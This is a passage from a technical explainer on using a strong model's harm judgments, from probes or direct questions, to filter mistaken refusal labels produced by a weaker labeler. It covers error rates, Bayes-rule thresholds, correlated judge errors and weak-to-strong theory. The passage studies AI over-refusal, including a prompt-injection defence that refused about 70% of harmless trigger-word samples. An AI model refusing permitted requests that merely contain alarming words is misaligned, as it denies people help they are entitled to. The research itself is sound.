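| 0.05 | not reached | 19,000 | 790 |

Wu and Wei found that the lowest error a model could reach followed a power law in its size *N*:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

For Qwen2.5 on general harm, the probe's error fell by about a quarter with each doubling of the model's size (α = 0.412). This favours using the strong model as the judge, since a larger model gives a more accurate probe from fewer labels.

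By the same table, 200 labels would leave a 7B model with an error between 0.15 and 0.20. That is only a rough guide to Latent Guard, because the probe in the table reads every layer at every token. Wu and Wei also tested a simpler probe that reads one token at one layer. For separating true statements from false ones, it was the better choice for Qwen2.5-32B up to about 9,100 labels. A developer with only a few hundred trusted labels would probably do best with the simpler probe.

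The labels have to come from somewhere other than the weak labeler, or at least the developer has to know what kind of mistakes it makes. In the running example, 60% of the requests labeled "refuse" are harmful, and so are about 3% of those labeled "comply". If the errors are scattered at random, the false refusals look on average like other harmless requests, and the difference between the two groups is

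(0.60 − 0.03) · v = 0.57v

This is shorter than the true harmfulness direction but points the same way. If the weak labeler instead refuses whenever a request mentions killing, the two groups also differ in how often they contain the word. The direction then shifts towards the one that represents the word, and the probe repeats the mistakes it was meant to find. Contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction without labels, avoids this particular problem.

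Probes need more labels to learn company-specific rules. In Wu and Wei's policy-violation dataset, each pair shows the same content with two different policy clauses, only one of which the content breaks. A probe on the 7B model needed 11,000 labels to reach an error of 0.15 and 220,000 to reach 0.10, and no model reached 0.05. Wu and Wei suspect that this dataset fitted their power law less closely because its labels, which mix human votes, listed categories and model judgments, are noisy. The task itself is also harder, because general harmfulness is the same on both sides of a pair and so can't help the probe tell them apart. A rule against recommending particular medicines would be hard to learn for the same reason.

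### Public datasets and the words in them

Wu and Wei built their own data because public safety datasets were too easy or too small. They examined 26 and could also test a "bag of words" classifier on 14 of them. This classifier uses the words in a text but ignores nearly all of their order, and it has no access to a language model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. With only 32 labels, their probes reached 0.90 or more on half of the 14.

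High accuracy on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects harmfulness. It may be detecting vocabulary, which also misleads the weak labeler in the example about killing the lights. Scores also vary a lot between datasets. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores, which account for both misses and false alarms, for probes on Llama-3.1-8B of 99% on WildJailbreak but only 83% on BeaverTails and 84% on AEGIS 2.0.

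Minimal pairs reduce the problem because the shared words largely cancel. If the developer builds the direction from *n* pairs, it is

v = (1/n) · Σᵢ (hᵢ,harmful − hᵢ,harmless)

and whatever the two members of a pair have in common drops out of each difference. Even this isn't perfect. When Claude wrote the roughly 520,000 general-harm pairs, "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 13,896 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one. Wu and Wei had tracked such words while the pairs were being written, and a later round of edits cut the excess to 7,377. A separate check also questioned the label of at least one request in 5.26% of the pairs, mostly harmful requests that seemed too mild or unclear.

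### New kinds of request

A probe may also fail on types of harm that its examples leave out. Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard, with the same 200 examples, on ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations between users and a chatbot. Qwen2's probe correctly classified 80.1% of the safe inputs but only 34% of the unsafe ones, and Llama 3's probe 83.5% and 31.7%. Llama Guard did better on both, with 92.6% and 47.2%. Filtering with either probe would remove many false refusals of requests like these, but also about two thirds of the correct refusals.

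On an OpenAI moderation dataset, the probes for Qwen2 and Llama 3 detected 20% to 53% of the unsafe texts, depending on the category. Zhao and colleagues then included a small number of harmful examples from the same dataset in the harmful average, such as 50 from the sexual category, and detection rose to at least 83% in every category.

This repair seems to take little effort, but it was tested only on unsafe texts. Moving the harmful average closer to the new material could also make the probe classify more harmless texts as harmful. Without any added examples, Llama 2's probe detected about 80% to 94% of the unsafe texts in each category, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a more unified representation of harm. But it also classified nearly two thirds of the safe inputs in ToxicChat as harmful, so a filter built on it would keep most of the false refusals on that dataset.

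The poor transfer probably has to do with how the models represent different harms. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the inverted question with requests from this category, subtracting the category's own direction produced "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so in 32% of cases, and subtracting the average direction over all categories did so in 52%. A single harmfulness direction works unevenly across categories, so a filter that uses one is likely to lose more correct catches in the categories that its examples cover badly.

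One remedy is to train a separate probe for each category *k* and take the highest score:

f(h) = maxₖ σ(wₖ·h + bₖ)

where σ converts a score into a number between 0 and 1. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) tested this on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a dataset the probes had not trained on. With Llama-3.1-8B it worked well in the middle layers and less well in the first and last. With Qwen2-7B accuracy was much lower, and the combined probe tended to call harmful requests safe. The safe examples in this test were school mathematics problems, which say nothing about harmless requests with alarming words.

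### When the probe is worse than the answer

*False Sense of Security* argues that probes fail on unfamiliar data because they learn superficial patterns in the examples. In three models, malicious prompts and "cleaned" prompts with a different meaning had similar activations, while prompts from other sources formed separate clusters. The same models were almost always right when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. The paper concludes that the models understand harmfulness but that the probes don't use this understanding. If so, a probe could be less accurate than asking the model directly.

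However, the direct questions in that comparison were easy, and Latent Guard did well on the harder prompts in XSTest, which a detector of alarming words could not have done. The two findings are compatible if what a probe measures depends on the examples used to build it. A probe built from questions about weapons and questions about cooking will partly measure topic, and may classify a harmless question about weapons as harmful.

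A developer can test for this before filtering, using pairs of requests that were not used to build the probe, such as XSTest's "kill a person" and "kill a Python process". A probe that responds mainly to the word "kill" will give both requests high scores, while one that measures harm will separate them. The developer can also ask the model about the same pairs directly. XSTest is small, so a developer who uses some of its prompts to build the probe will need to write more pairs, preferably in the categories that the weak labeler refuses most often.

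## How is a harm judgment turned into a filter or a weight?

Suppose the strong model gives "How do I kill the lights in this room?" a harm score of 0.1. The developer still has to decide whether 0.1 is low enough to overrule the weak labeler, and what to do with the refusal label if it is.

### Discard, relabel, reweight or review

Let *p* be the strong model's probability that a request is harmful, taken from a direct question or a probe and then calibrated. There are four basic rules:

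```
for each request x that the weak labeler refused:
    p = strong model's probability that x is harmful

    discard:   if p < t, remove x from the training data
    relabel:   if p < t, change the label to "comply"
    reweight:  keep the refusal, but multiply its loss by w(p)
    review:    if t1 < p < t2, send x to a person
```

A developer can combine them, for example by relabeling when *p* is very low and paying for review when it is middling.

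Discarding a label does less damage than relabeling when the strong model is wrong. If it judges a request for a poison recipe to be harmless, discarding loses one correct refusal, while relabeling teaches the student to comply. When the strong model is right, relabeling does more good, because the student then sees a question about killing something labeled as one it should answer. This fits the results of Nahum and colleagues, who found that flipping labels worked better than removing them when the models were confident. When they picked the labels at random, removing worked better, because most of those labels were correct and flipping made them wrong.

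Reweighting has a less obvious limit. If all 100 harmless requests containing "kill" carry refusals, and the developer gives each a weight of 0.1, the student that best fits the data still refuses all 100, because no label in the data favours complying with them. A low weight leaves the student closer to its original behaviour, since training stops well before a perfect fit, but it helps most when similar requests carry "comply" labels. The developer can add the missing "comply" labels by training on both labels for each request, with weight *w* on "refuse" and 1 − *w* on "comply".

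### Combining the judgment with the label

A threshold of 0.5 looks natural, because it discards a refusal whenever the strong model thinks the request is more likely harmless. But it ignores the fact that the weak labeler refused, which is itself evidence of harm. In the running example, the weak labeler refuses 90% of harmful requests and 15% of harmless ones, so a harmful request is six times as likely to get a refusal. Bayes' rule combines the two pieces of evidence:

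P(harmful | refused, p) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.15(1 − p))

The numerator is the probability that the request is harmful and the weak labeler refuses it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the request is harmless and the weak labeler refuses it.

| Strong model's *p* | Probability of harm after the refusal |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 |

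A filter that discards every refusal with *p* below 0.5 would drop the request with *p* = 0.2, although that request is more likely harmful than not. The combined probability of harm reaches 0.5 when *p* is about 0.14. If discarding a correct refusal is four times as bad as keeping a false one, the developer should discard only when the combined probability is below 0.2, which means a *p* below 0.04.

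The combined probability can also serve as the weight *w(p)*. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, derived a close relative of it. Their weight is the probability of a label under the true labeling divided by its probability under the noisy one:

β = P(true label | x) / P(noisy label | x)

They proved that, with these weights on every example, the expected loss on noisy labels equals the expected loss on true labels. For a refusal in the running example, β is the combined probability divided by 0.9, so 0.60 becomes 0.67. The increase makes up for the 10% of harmful requests that the weak labeler let through.

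Burns and colleagues tried a simpler combination, multiplying the probabilities from the weak and strong models, rescaling them to sum to 1 and using the result as the training target. In early tests this beat plain training on two tasks but did much worse than their auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the student's own predictions into the target. Their classes were roughly balanced. The product would mislead in the running example, where only a fifth of requests are harmful. Multiplying the 0.6 share of refusals that are correct by a *p* of 0.2 and rescaling gives 0.27 instead of 0.60, because both numbers already reflect how rare harmful requests are, so the product counts that rarity twice.

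The same rarity affects calibration. If the developer calibrates the strong model on a benchmark where half the items are harmful, a score of 0.5 on that benchmark corresponds to a *p* of only 0.2 in the running example.

### Estimating the error rates and the threshold

In practice, the developer doesn't know the weak labeler's error rates, but can estimate them with *Rank Pruning*, the method in *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017). It estimates the false-refusal rate as the share labeled "refuse" among requests that a classifier confidently rates harmless, and the miss rate as the share labeled "comply" among those it confidently rates harmful. But the confidently harmless requests will mostly be ordinary ones, which the weak labeler seldom refuses. The estimated false-refusal rate is therefore likely to be too low for harmless requests that sound harmful, such as questions about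 killing the lights. Checking a random sample by hand avoids this bias.

When *p* is poorly calibrated, a threshold can adapt to the scores the model usually gives. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) sets a separate threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class on examples carrying its label. If the strong model gives requests labeled "comply" an average probability of 0.9 of being harmless, a refusal label counts as suspect when the model gives its request at least a 0.9 probability of being harmless. For a more cautious model whose average is 0.4, the threshold is 0.4. A request that meets the thresholds for both classes goes to the one with the higher probability. In tests by Chong and colleagues on tweets, adding confident learning to a pretrained model's own ranking of suspect labels brought little or no improvement, so its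 main use here would be to decide where to cut off the ranking.

No single threshold suits every kind of request. Mishra and colleagues set a probe's threshold using harmless prompts that contain alarming words. At that threshold, the probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, while the models refused 4% of them. A filter using the same threshold would keep most false refusals of jailbreak-style prompts.

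### When mistakes follow the wording

The Bayes' rule calculation assumes that the weak labeler's decision is independent of the strong model's judgment, given whether the request is really harmful. Using 15% for every request also assumes that all harmless requests are equally likely to be refused. Liu and Tao, as well as Northcutt and colleagues, make a similar assumption, known as class-conditional noise. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) contrasts it with instance-dependent noise, where the chance of a wrong label also varies with the example.

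A weak labeler that reacts to the word "kill" produces instance-dependent noise. Suppose that 800 of the 8,000 harmless requests contain alarming words and that it refuses 70% of them. For these requests, a refusal is only 1.3 times as likely if the request is harmful, so it says little about harm. At *p* = 0.2,

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.24

instead of 0.60. For the question about the lights, with its *p* of 0.1, the result falls from 0.40 to 0.125. The other 7,200 harmless requests must then have a refusal rate of about 9% to keep the overall rate at 15%, and for them a *p* of 0.2 gives 0.72. The average rate makes the filter too trusting of refusals triggered by alarming words and too suspicious of the rest.

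A rate of 70% is high but has been observed elsewhere. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested models trained to resist prompt injection, where text that an AI agent reads contains hidden instructions. One training method, StruQ, produced models that refused 70% to 71% of harmless samples with trigger words, including a line of documentation about how to "ignore whitespace differences". The test had only 61 samples. Moderation classifiers can be much less sensitive. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false-alarm rate of one classifier, Granite, rose from 1.77% on harmless prompts with one trigger word to 10.62% on those with three, while two others raised no false alarms. Outside safety, *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) found that language models' labeling mistakes tend to fall in a few plausible wrong classes that vary with the example, which makes them harder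 to handle than mistakes that depend only on the true class.

The developer can estimate separate error rates for requests with and without alarming words, but this requires checking more examples by hand. It also doesn't help with errors that the strong model shares with the weak labels. If the word "kill" also raises the strong model's *p* for the question about the lights to 0.8, the combined probability is 0.84 even with the 70% rate.

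Independence also fails if the strong model has access to the weak labels before it judges. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses methods that put weakly labeled examples in the strong model's prompt and have it produce new labels. These new labels already draw on the weak labeler's judgments, so applying Bayes' rule afterwards counts those judgments twice.

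### Checking only refusals, or every label

All four rules above are *one-sided*, since they leave "comply" labels alone. A *two-sided* filter also flags "comply" labels on requests that the strong model judges harmful, so it could correct some of the weak labeler's 200 misses in the running example.

Two-sided methods are common in other settings. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the strong model's own label wherever a classifier predicts that the strong model can answer correctly, and the weak label everywhere else. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (2025) trains a classifier on a language model's labels, uses the classifier to relabel the whole dataset, and repeats.

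For over-refusal, the danger is that the second side adds new false refusals. At the false-alarm rate that Hu measured for Qwen2.5-32B across seven benchmarks, a cut at 0.5 would turn nearly 1,300 of the 6,800 correct "comply" labels into refusals. The weak labeler made only 1,200 false refusals to begin with. The real number would probably be lower, because benchmark items are harder than ordinary requests, but the threshold for "comply" labels clearly needs to be much stricter. By Bayes' rule,

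P(harmful | complied, p) = 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.85(1 − p))

which exceeds one half only when *p* is above about 0.89. Even then, sending the request for review may be wiser than relabeling it.

### Judging before or during training

The developer can collect all the harm judgments before the student sees any weak labels, and keep them fixed. Alternatively, the student can judge the requests again as it trains. Rejudging may help because training teaches the student the task, which a base model may need to learn. But training on the weak labels also teaches it the labels' mistakes.

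For the question about the lights, with the 15% rate, *p* is 0.1 before training and the combined probability is 0.40. If the student learns to match that figure, rejudging and applying Bayes' rule again gives 0.80, and a third round gives 0.96. The student now endorses the mistaken refusal without any new evidence, because the procedure has counted that refusal three times. Real training won't follow these numbers exactly, but any procedure that treats a trained student's opinion as independent of its training labels has this problem.

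*Out-of-fold prediction* reduces it by making sure that no model judges an example it has trained on:

```
split the requests into k groups
for each group g:
    train a fresh copy of the student on the weak labels of the other groups
    use that copy to judge the requests in g
```

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, split a training set of written replies into two groups, where Northcutt and colleagues had used four. They had found that fine-tuned models were more accurate than their training data on new prompts, but expected the models to repeat the data's mistakes on prompts they had trained on. So they trained one model on each half of the data and had it write replies for the other half. A supervisor (a small model or a person working under time pressure) compared each new reply with the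 original, and the researchers replaced the original if the supervisor preferred the new one.

In the experiments with model supervisors, at most 15% of the replies were changed per round, starting with those where the supervisor was most confident. After each round, a new model was trained from the original pretrained one so that it wouldn't inherit the previous model's errors. Replacing replies without any comparison made results worse. One of the three tasks mixed ordinary instructions with refusals of unsafe ones, but the supervisor decided which replies to keep, whereas in a refusal filter the strong model decides.

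Out-of-fold prediction works better against memorised mistakes than against mistakes that follow a rule. If the 100 requests containing "kill" are spread evenly over four groups, each copy of the student trains on 75 of them, learns to refuse requests with that word, and applies the rule to the other 25. Putting all 100 in the same group would prevent this, though a copy might still learn a similar rule from requests containing "shoot" or "destroy". Burns and colleagues took a similar precaution by keeping examples that shared a question or premise in the same half when they split data between the weak supervisor and the student.

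For a chat model that can already answer questions about harm, fixing its judgments before training is simpler and avoids the problem. Out-of-fold prediction makes more sense for a base model that needs some training before its judgments are useful.

### Restoring the balance of refusals and answers

Filtering changes how many refusals the student is trained on. In the running example, 30% of the weak labels are refusals. At Qwen2.5-32B's error rates, discarding suspect refusals leaves 1,866 of the 3,000 refusals, or 21% of the remaining data. That is close to the true share of harmful requests, but far fewer refusals may be enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which training data with about 5% refusals was often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts.

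Heavier filtering can change the mix of the data as well as shrink it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to filter 92,840 pairs of replies from two safety datasets, keeping only pairs where the preferred reply was safe and the other unsafe. Only 11.8% of the pairs remained, and one dataset's share of the total rose from 47% to 64%. Filters may also favour easy examples, as *Trust Functions* (2026) reports for a method that selects weak labels using the weak model's internal activations. A refusal filter could likewise remove subtle requests and keep blatant ones.

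After removing errors, Northcutt and colleagues rebalance the classes by weighting each one by the estimated number of examples that truly belong to it, divided by the number of those that carry the correct label. In the running example, the weights are 2,000 / 1,800 = 1.11 for refusals and 8,000 / 6,800 = 1.18 for "comply".

These weights restore the overall balance but hardly affect the balance among requests with alarming words. The weak labeler refuses 560 of the 800 harmless requests of this kind and 900 of 1,000 harmful ones. The table shows what happens if a perfect filter finds all 560 false refusals.

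| Labels on requests with alarming words | Refuse | Comply | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | 1,460 | 340 | 81% |
| False refusals discarded | 900 | 340 | 73% |
| False refusals relabeled | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| Correct labels | 1,000 | 800 | 56% |

Even with a perfect filter, discarding examples leaves refusals on 73% of these requests, and the class weights only reduce that to 71%. Upweighting the 340 "comply" examples would help, but it would also increase the influence of the 100 that are harmful requests the weak labeler missed.

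Adding new harmless requests that contain alarming words may be the better fix, and a small number may be enough. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracted the cues in harmful training examples that lead models to refuse, then generated 248 harmless examples to match them. Training with these caused less over-refusal than training with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The new examples need "comply" labels from a person or another trusted source, not from the weak labeler.

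## When does a filter remove more mistakes than correct catches?

In the running example, the share of the weak labeler's refusals that are correct, *q*, is 0.6. Let *a* be the share of false refusals that a filter discards, and *b* the share of correct catches that it discards. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 2011) distinguishes two errors a filter can make, which are discarding a good label, which happens here at rate *b*, and keeping a bad one, which happens at rate 1 − *a*.

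### Correctness and cost

Of all the original refusals, a share q(1 − b) are correct and survive the filter, and a share (1 − q)(1 − a) are false and survive it. The share of correct labels among the kept refusals is therefore

q(1 − b) / [q(1 − b) + (1 − q)(1 − a)]

The effect of the filter is easier to see in the ratio of correct to false refusals, which changes from q / (1 − q) to

q / (1 − q) × (1 − b) / (1 − a)

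The last factor is above 1 whenever *a* exceeds *b*, so correctness rises whenever the filter discards a larger share of the false refusals than of the correct ones. Discarding refusals at random makes *a* and *b* equal, so even a filter that does slightly better than chance raises correctness.

A developer also cares about what the filter throws away. Let c_F be the cost of leaving a false refusal in the training data and c_L the cost of losing a correct catch. The filter gives a net gain only if

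(1 − q) · a · c_F > q · b · c_L

The break-even ratio, (1 − q)a / (qb), is the number of false refusals the filter removes for each correct catch it loses. The filter is worth using if the harm of losing a correct catch, divided by the harm of keeping a false refusal, is less than this ratio. The table compares a sharp filter with a blunt one on the 3,000 refusals.

| | Sharp filter | Blunt filter |
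|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| *b* | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| False refusals discarded | 960 | 480 |
| Correct catches discarded | 180 | 540 |
| Correct share of kept refusals | 87% | 64% |
| Break-even ratio | 5.3 | 0.89 |

Both filters raise correctness above the original 60%. But the blunt filter removes more correct catches than mistakes, so it is worth using only if losing a correct catch does less damage than a false refusal, and few developers would accept that premise. The sharp filter is worth using even if a lost catch does four times as much damage as a false refusal.

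If losing a correct refusal is as bad as keeping a false one, the condition becomes *a* / *b* > *q* / (1 − *q*), so a more accurate weak labeler is harder to improve on. *a* must be more than 1.5 times *b* when *q* is 0.6, and more than nine times *b* when *q* is 0.9. With *q* at 0.9, the sharp filter would discard 240 false refusals and 270 correct ones out of 3,000, even though the share of refusals that are correct would rise from 90% to 98%.

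A filter can also discard many correct catches even when most of the refusals it keeps are correct. At the error rates that Hu measured across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B would both leave a set of refusals that is about 88% correct, so a developer who checked only the quality of the kept labels would see no difference between them. But Qwen2.5-32B would remove 6.2 false refusals for each correct catch it lost, while OLMo-2-7B would remove only 1.1, because it would discard more than half of the correct catches.

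### Discarding compared with relabeling

The table shows how discarding and relabeling suspect refusals affect the labels on harmful and harmless requests.

| Labels | Harmful requests marked "comply" | Harmless requests marked "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels | 10% | 15% |
| Sharp filter, discarding | 11% | 3.4% |
| Sharp filter, relabeling | 19% | 3.0% |
| Blunt filter, discarding | 14% | 9.6% |
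| Blunt filter, relabeling | 37% | 9.0% |

With the sharp filter, refusals of harmless requests fall to about 3% whether the filter discards examples or relabels them. But relabeling gives a wrong "comply" label to the 180 harmful requests that discarding would mistakenly remove. With the weak labeler's own 200 misses, 380 of the 2,000 harmful requests are then labeled "comply". Discarding leaves only the original 200, out of the remaining 1,820.

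With the blunt filter, relabeling leaves 1,460 wrong labels, more than the weak labeler's original 1,400. Relabeling therefore needs a filter with a low *b*.

### Errors that the two models share

The rates *a* and *b* apply only to requests the weak labeler refused, so estimating them from the strong model's error rates on all requests can be misleading.

In the running example, the weak labeler refuses 560 of the 800 harmless requests that contain alarming words and 640 of the other 7,200. Suppose the strong model wrongly calls 60% of the first group harmful and 5% of the rest. The filter then finds only 832 of the 1,200 false refusals, so *a* is 0.69. The strong model's false-alarm rate across all 8,000 harmless requests is 10.5%, which would suggest an *a* of almost 0.9. That estimate is too high because nearly half of the wrongly refused requests contain alarming words.

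This calculation still assumes that, within each group, the two models make their mistakes independently. To drop that assumption, let *w* be the share of harmless requests that the weak labeler refuses, *s* the share that the strong model calls harmful, and *ρ* the correlation between these errors. Then

a = 1 − s − ρ · √(s(1 − s)(1 − w) / w)

When *w* is 0.15 and *s* is 0.1, *a* is about 0.9 − 0.71ρ, so it falls from 0.9 when the errors are independent to 0.54 when their correlation ρ is 0.5.

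In the extreme case, the strong model also has a false-alarm rate of 0.15 and makes all its false alarms on the requests that the weak labeler wrongly refused. The correlation is then 1 and *a* is 0. If the strong model classifies every harmful request correctly, it is right on 88% of the dataset, yet the filter keeps all 3,000 refusals. More generally, whenever *a* equals *b*, a judge's verdicts don't help the developer identify mistaken refusals, however accurate they are on other requests.

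Shared misses instead make *b* lower than the strong model's overall miss rate. If the strong model mostly misses harmful requests that the weak labeler also let through, those requests have no refusal labels for the filter to remove. When the two models are similar, the filter may therefore remove few correct catches but also few mistakes.

No published work seems to measure *ρ* for refusals, but some measures it for models that judge which of two replies is better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares frontier models with open-weight models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. On RewardBench, a benchmark for such judgments, the average error correlation was 0.56 among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, but 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which concerns the safety of replies, the paper's averages imply a correlation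 of roughly 0.16 between the two kinds of judge.

If those figures carried over to harmless requests in the formula above, *a* would be 0.85 at a correlation of 0.07, 0.79 at 0.16 and 0.50 at 0.56. This favours a weak labeler much less capable than the strong model. But misleading words could make the errors of a small and a large model more alike, and the pairs in these datasets weren't chosen to contain such words.

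The relationship between the models may matter too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more similar among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found a family effect on one dataset but not on RewardBench. A different kind of judge may still make the same errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judge called Jev, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other offered little gain.

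Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. Suppose three judges each have the sharp filter's rates, and the developer discards a refusal when at least two of them call the request harmless. If their errors are independent, Brodley and Friedl's formulas for a majority vote give an *a* of 0.90 and a *b* of 0.03, so the filter removes 21 false refusals for each correct catch it discards. If all three make the same errors, the rates stay at 0.8 and 0.1.

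Comparing the models with each other can't reveal the errors they share. Li and Cai prove a version of this for linear learners. They construct two situations in which a developer has unlimited unlabeled data and the supervisors give the same outputs in both, but the best weighting of the supervisors differs because the true answers differ. Brodley and Friedl warn that held-out weak labels contain the same systematic errors, so testing against them doesn't help either.

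The developer therefore has to check some refusals by hand. A random sample of 200 from the running example would contain about 120 correct catches. If the sharp filter discarded 12 of them, the 95% interval for *b* would run from about 0.06 to 0.17. Even if *a* were known to be 0.8, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 9. A sample of that size is large enough to distinguish the sharp filter from the blunt one but too small to settle a close decision.

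### When the student corrects the labels itself

How much a false refusal label hurts the student depends on what the student would have learned from it. If the student would have answered the request even after training on the label, discarding it has almost no benefit.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, give a simple condition for this. They analyse a linear classifier trained on machine-generated labels after a filter has removed some of them. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if the original share of wrong labels is below

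p* = 1 / (1 + (1 − a) / (1 − b))

where *a* and *b* are now the shares of all wrong and all correct labels that the filter discards. This amounts to requiring that more than half of the kept labels be correct. Without a filter, *p** is one half, so a labeler that is right most of the time is already good enough and filtering adds nothing.

The theorem assumes two equally common classes with the same error and discard rates. It uses only the labels' overall error rate, so it gives the same result for 1,200 scattered mistakes as for 1,200 mistakes tied to a particular word. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) lets the error rate vary with the example and gives conditions under which a classifier still learns the true rule. Under stronger conditions, two common methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, learn it at the same rate as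 they would from correct labels.

A weak labeler that always gives the same answer to the same request doesn't make random errors. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) start from this fact in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and ask whether mislabeled examples have correctly labeled neighbours, such as paraphrases. A weak labeler may mark "How do I kill the lights in this room?" as "refuse" but "How do I switch off the lights in this room?" as "comply". A student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy the mistake on the first without also getting the second wrong.

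They measure this with an expansion constant *c*. Take any large enough set of correctly labeled requests on which the student is right and consistent across neighbours. If it makes up a share *u* of the correctly labeled requests, its neighbours must include more than a share *cu* of the mislabeled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, the theorem simplifies to

true error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c)

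where *α* is the weak labeler's error rate within one class and *d* is the share of its labels in that class with which the student disagrees. The theorem requires *α* to be below one half and the student to fit the weak labels reasonably well. The full version adds a term for requests on which the student is inconsistent.

For harmless requests in the running example, *α* is 0.15. If the student also disagrees with 15% of the labels and *c* is 0.9, the student's true error is at most 0.0975, so it must have corrected some of the mistakes. If *c* is 0.5, the limit is 0.1875, which doesn't guarantee any improvement.

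Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a labeler similar to the one in the example about killing the lights. It marked film reviews positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse. The student was a linear classifier that read a pretrained model's representation of each review. On negative reviews, the labeler's error rate was 11% and the student's was 4% in the worst of five runs. On positive reviews, the labeler's was 33% and the student's was 35%. The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones so, as the theory predicted, the student corrected mistakes in the negative class but not in the positive one.

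A student can sometimes correct mistakes triggered by a word, but only if the example has the right neighbours and the student represents them similarly. A student that sees only which words a review contains could learn the labeler's rule instead. For refusals, the student must also distinguish "kill a person" from "kill a Python process", so two requests can't count as neighbours just because their wording is similar.

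Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about training directly on weak labels. In their model, the strong model already contains several possible concepts, and the weak labels should indicate which one to use. Training on those labels while holding the student near its original state with strength *η* leaves an expected error of at least

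(1 / (1 + η))² · B_weak² + (η / (1 + η))² · B_strong²

where the two *B* terms are the biases of the weak labeler and of the original strong model. Setting *η* to zero keeps all of the weak labeler's bias, and a very large *η* keeps all of the strong model's. If both squared biases are 4, even the best compromise leaves an error of at least 2.

Relabeling can provably do better if the strong model infers the intended concept from weakly labeled examples in its prompt. As the number of examples grows, the chance that the model picks a wrong concept shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes that the concepts are unrelated, that the weak labels are unrelated to every wrong concept, and that the model treats the examples as independent. The second assumption fails if the weak labeler refuses at alarming words and the strong model has "refuse at alarming words" as a concept.

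The two accounts differ partly because they make different assumptions about errors. Lang and colleagues assume that correctly labeled neighbours can outweigh mistakes, while Somerstep and colleagues assume the weak labeler is biased in the same direction everywhere. They also use different baselines. Somerstep and colleagues count training as a success only if the student beats the original strong model, and in their mathematics tests, training GPT-3.5-Turbo on weak answers often made it worse. A student could likewise refuse fewer harmless requests than the weak labeler but more than it did before training.

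Later theoretical work suggests that the length of training and the number of weak labels also matter. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a linear network teaching a two-layer one, and finds that a student with plenty of data corrects its teacher's labels early but can lose the benefit if training continues. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that in two-stage linear regression, trained to convergence, the student beats its teacher only with an intermediate number of weak labels, because too few leave it short of information and too many pass on the teacher's noise. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that the student's error can scale with the square of the teacher's in favourable conditions, but that in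 others there is no improvement. These are small mathematical models, but they suggest trying early stopping before building a filter, since it takes little effort and may remove some of the same mistakes.

A filter's effect on the student can depend more on which mistakes it removes than on how many. In the example where *a* was 0.69, the filter discards 832 false refusals, 608 of them on requests without alarming words. The weak labeler refuses only 9% of harmless requests of that kind, so a student would probably have answered most of those 608 anyway. The other 224 are on requests with alarming words, where 70% of the labels on harmless requests are wrong. Lang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this group on its own, because the group's error rate is above one half.

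If the student can tell these 800 harmless requests from harmful ones, it needs only a majority of "comply" labels among them to learn to answer them. Discarding the false refusals that the filter finds produces that majority if it finds more than 57% of the 560, while relabeling them requires finding more than 29%. The strong model in the example finds 40%, so the student still learns to refuse after discarding, which leaves 336 refusals and 240 "comply" labels, but learns to answer after relabeling, which leaves 336 and 464.

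## What have experiments on filtering weak labels found?

Researchers have tested filters on weak labels for question answering, preferences between chatbot replies, mathematics, code and chess, but these experiments didn't include refusals. They can still show whether filtering improves the student, which can't be determined from the share of correct labels alone, and how much the result depends on whose judgments the filter uses. Some filters use the strong model's judgments, as a refusal filter would. Others combine them with the weak labeler's judgments or use only signals from the weak labeler.

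### When the strong model knows the answer

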